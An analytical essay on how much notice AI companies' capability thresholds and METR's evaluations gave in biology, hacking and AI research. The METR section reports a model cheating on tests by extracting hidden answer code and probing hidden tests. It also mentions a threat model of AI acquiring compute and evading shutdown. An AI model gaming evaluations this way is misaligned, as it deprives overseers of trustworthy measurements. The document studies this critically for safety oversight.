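In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". One reason was that models were quickly mastering the tests. Researchers released the biology benchmark LAB-Bench in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, close to the experts' 79%. Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to start arguing that close monitoring made a dangerous model safe, but he thought they were "not at all" ready to make that case.

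### OpenAI's warnings on biology and hacking

OpenAI issued its biology warning a day after Anthropic's. In the February 2025 system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It repeated the warning in June. On 17 July, 142 days after the first warning, it launched ChatGPT Agent with the additional safeguards switched on and treated it as High in biology. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and described the decision as a precaution.

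It is less clear whether the designation came early enough. In April 2025, o3 had already scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, twice the average of expert virologists, and OpenAI kept that model below High. A good score on written questions doesn't prove a model can help a novice in a laboratory, so OpenAI may have been right. But the threshold depends on how much a model helps people, and OpenAI published no measurement of that for either model.

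OpenAI gave its warning on hacking when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, on 19 November 2025. It judged the model to be below High but expected a later one to cross the threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, 78 days later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It added monitoring and limited some uses to people whose identity and purpose it had checked.

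OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers a flagship model called Sol, a cheaper one called Terra and the cheapest, Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The designation had spread from a single product to the cheapest model in the range in about a year for biology and five months for cybersecurity. A trigger set below High no longer gives OpenAI advance warning in these two fields. OpenAI now needs a trigger for its next threshold, Critical, and has to rely on safeguards in the meantime.

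None of the three models reached High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's category for models that speed up AI research.

### Google DeepMind's alert

Google DeepMind reported in June 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. The company thought a revised model might reach the critical capability level within a few months, so it sped up work on safeguards and began its response plan.

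According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company planned to publish its detailed technical report only once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. People could already use the model by then. A warning published on that schedule helps the company prepare but gives users and governments less notice.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also reached the alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, not the critical level. Google came to the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded the alert in *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* and noted that the model had more cyber capability than its predecessor.

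The alert had therefore been on for about eight months without Google reporting that a model had reached the critical level. Google may have set the trigger cautiously, leaving a large buffer, or the models may have come closer to the critical level than the company recognised. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what result would have convinced Google that a model had reached that level. Google also had no precise way to derive the critical level from expected harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "highly uncertain", because there are few past events to learn from.

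Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its critical levels in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, finds the boundaries unclear. For weapons, the two levels differ only in that the lower one refers to "significant" harm and the higher one to "severe" harm, and the commentary notes that Google doesn't explain how to tell them apart. It also criticizes the stealth level for not indicating which tests would show that a model has reached it. A company can't measure the buffer between two levels without defining where they lie.

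### METR's margin for OpenAI's models

METR has stated its margin more openly than any of the companies. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain money and computers, run itself on those computers and avoid being shut down. In August 2025, METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to either. In November it updated this argument and extended it for another six months.

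GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (with an interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours), slightly longer than GPT-5's. METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models, then projected each combination forward. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes.

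METR thought most other projection methods would give an upper limit below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger. A 20-hour horizon is 7.4 times as long as one of 2 hours and 42 minutes, a difference of 2.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the margin lasts about a year. If the true horizon was at the top of METR's interval and doubled every 89 days, the fastest of METR's later estimates, the margin lasts about five months, just long enough to reach April.

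The argument also depended on assumptions that measuring the horizon couldn't confirm. The trend had to continue without an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. OpenAI had to be right when it told METR that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared every technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. Agents also had to keep doing worse in real settings than on benchmarks. METR pointed out that earlier agents could solve hour-long programming tasks and still make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

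The task set was another weakness. METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its measured horizon would have been about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the tasks METR considered faulty. A perfect agent would score higher, but METR had little evidence that these tasks could measure a horizon of 13 hours, and less evidence for 20 hours.

Later models came close to the projection. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, although it came from a different company and METR tested it on a revised task set. That revision had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the projection's worst case by the same amount gives almost 21 hours, well above Opus 4.6's horizon. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even on the revised tasks, so it couldn't have checked whether a model had reached the adjusted worst case.

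By June, METR could no longer measure the starting point. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
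|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to almost 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon only from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 50 minutes, or about two months of progress. A developer using the old margin of 20 hours would have found GPT-5.6 Sol safely below it by one estimate and far above it by the other two.

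METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but measurements are supposed to show whether a model has departed from the trend, and a result that assumes the trend can't be used as evidence that the trend has held.

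In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents inside AI companies, whether the companies' agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' research. All three require access to a company's internal records, which the company can refuse to give.

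### Anthropic's models and AI research

Anthropic reported that by November 2025 all of its tests for AI research were close to saturation, meaning that Claude Opus 4.5 had almost reached the highest score they could measure. The median estimate from a group of its heaviest users was that the model made them twice as productive, though people have overestimated such gains before.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and limited answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the total, as a "no".

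METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed had it seen only the company's evidence. METR was reassured by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Such reports could have appeared only after people had used the model, so their absence couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release it. METR also objected that Anthropic considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

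In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, the speed set in its threshold (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR examined the same question with access to internal data and published its conclusion in November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

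*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how uncertain the measurement was. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's central estimate was a doubling of the earlier pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold set at a doubling could therefore find a defensible analysis that gave a lower figure.

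By early November, Anthropic was warning in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra thinks that progress is already twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that automation is a plausible cause, which is all the policy requires.

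Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to become nine times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration. Because new ideas get harder to find, Cotra puts the figure at perhaps 10 times today, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

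A tenfold speed-up was also METR's threshold for OpenAI's models in November 2025. Cotra's estimate doesn't contradict METR's forecast, which covered only six months and a different company. But if the estimate is right, a leading developer reached that threshold within a year after METR judged that OpenAI was unlikely to reach it within six months. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

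### A hacking model without a trigger

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies treated cyber attacks as a subject for further study and set no capability threshold for them. When Mythos Preview proved very capable at hacking in April 2026, the company limited access to selected organisations that could use the model for defence, although its policy did not require this.

The clearest early warning came when Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, got halfway through AISI's simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no trigger at that point. Anthropic still prevented wide access to Mythos Preview by withholding the model after testing it. Withholding it would not have helped if thieves had already taken the weights.

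### How much notice the alarms gave

The table counts from each company's first clear public warning to the day it began treating a model as having reached the threshold.

| Case | First warning | Treated as reached | Notice | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025 | May 2025 | 87 days | in place at release, with a gap found later |
| OpenAI, biology | February 2025 | July 2025 | 142 days | in place at launch |
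| OpenAI, hacking | November 2025 | February 2026 | 78 days | in place at launch |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | June 2025 | not by early 2026 | about 8 months or more | sped up after the alert |
| Anthropic, AI research | November 2025, when tests neared saturation | not by early November 2026 | up to 8 months, if the July models had crossed | no declaration to trigger them |

If effective compute grows 9x a year, the three completed cases correspond to buffers of 1.6x to 2.4x. At 35x a year, Anthropic's earlier estimate, they correspond to buffers of 2.1x to 4x. All are smaller than the 6x buffer Anthropic aimed for in 2023. But these figures are based on the time between two decisions by the same company, so the real margin could have been larger or smaller.

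The companies had safeguards ready because they started work on them before the public warning. Anthropic announced the ASL-3 standard in September 2023, 20 months before using it. A developer that needed six months and started only at the warning would have been late in all three completed cases.

In two of the five cases, Anthropic's biology and AI research, the tests became too easy for the models, or saturated. The same happened in METR's work on software. In AI research, saturation gave some warning, since it came almost eight months before the July models, but it was a poor alarm because nobody had decided beforehand what to do when it happened. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

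Companies also changed their rules while a warning was in effect. Anthropic revised its policy twice between its February 2025 warning and the release of Opus 4, and OpenAI replaced its framework between its biology warning and ChatGPT Agent. Google added its tracked levels about ten months after the Gemini 2.5 alert. Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold in April and July 2026, after it had run out of tests. OpenAI's hacking case is the only one in which the rules stayed the same throughout.

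A company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so some revisions are to be expected. But that is also when the company is under the most pressure to loosen its rules, and outsiders can tell whether a revision came from new knowledge or from pressure only if they can see the company's reasons.

### Precaution or discretion

The biology cases are the best evidence that precaution worked. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards when they could no longer rule out danger, without waiting for proof. If the models were harmless, the companies paid for some unnecessary classifiers and security, and users had some legitimate questions refused. The absence of a known catastrophe adds little to that evidence, because the models may never have reached the threshold.

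A sceptic would answer that the companies sacrificed little by taking these precautions, since both launched the model on the same day as the safeguards and neither had to give up a product. No fixed test score determined when to act. OpenAI put o3 below the threshold and ChatGPT Agent above it, and Google kept an alert on for months while judging each new model to be below the critical level. The companies may have judged every case correctly, but by then the buffer they described was mostly their own assessment of how worried to be.

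AI research fits the sceptic's account better. A company that declares this threshold crossed may have to restrict the models its own researchers use every day, and slow down while its competitors continue. In this case, the tests had also run out, the definition had changed twice, and an outside evaluator with access to internal data thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in and letting it publish its disagreement. But because of the company's redactions, outsiders can't check whether the models crossed the threshold in July.
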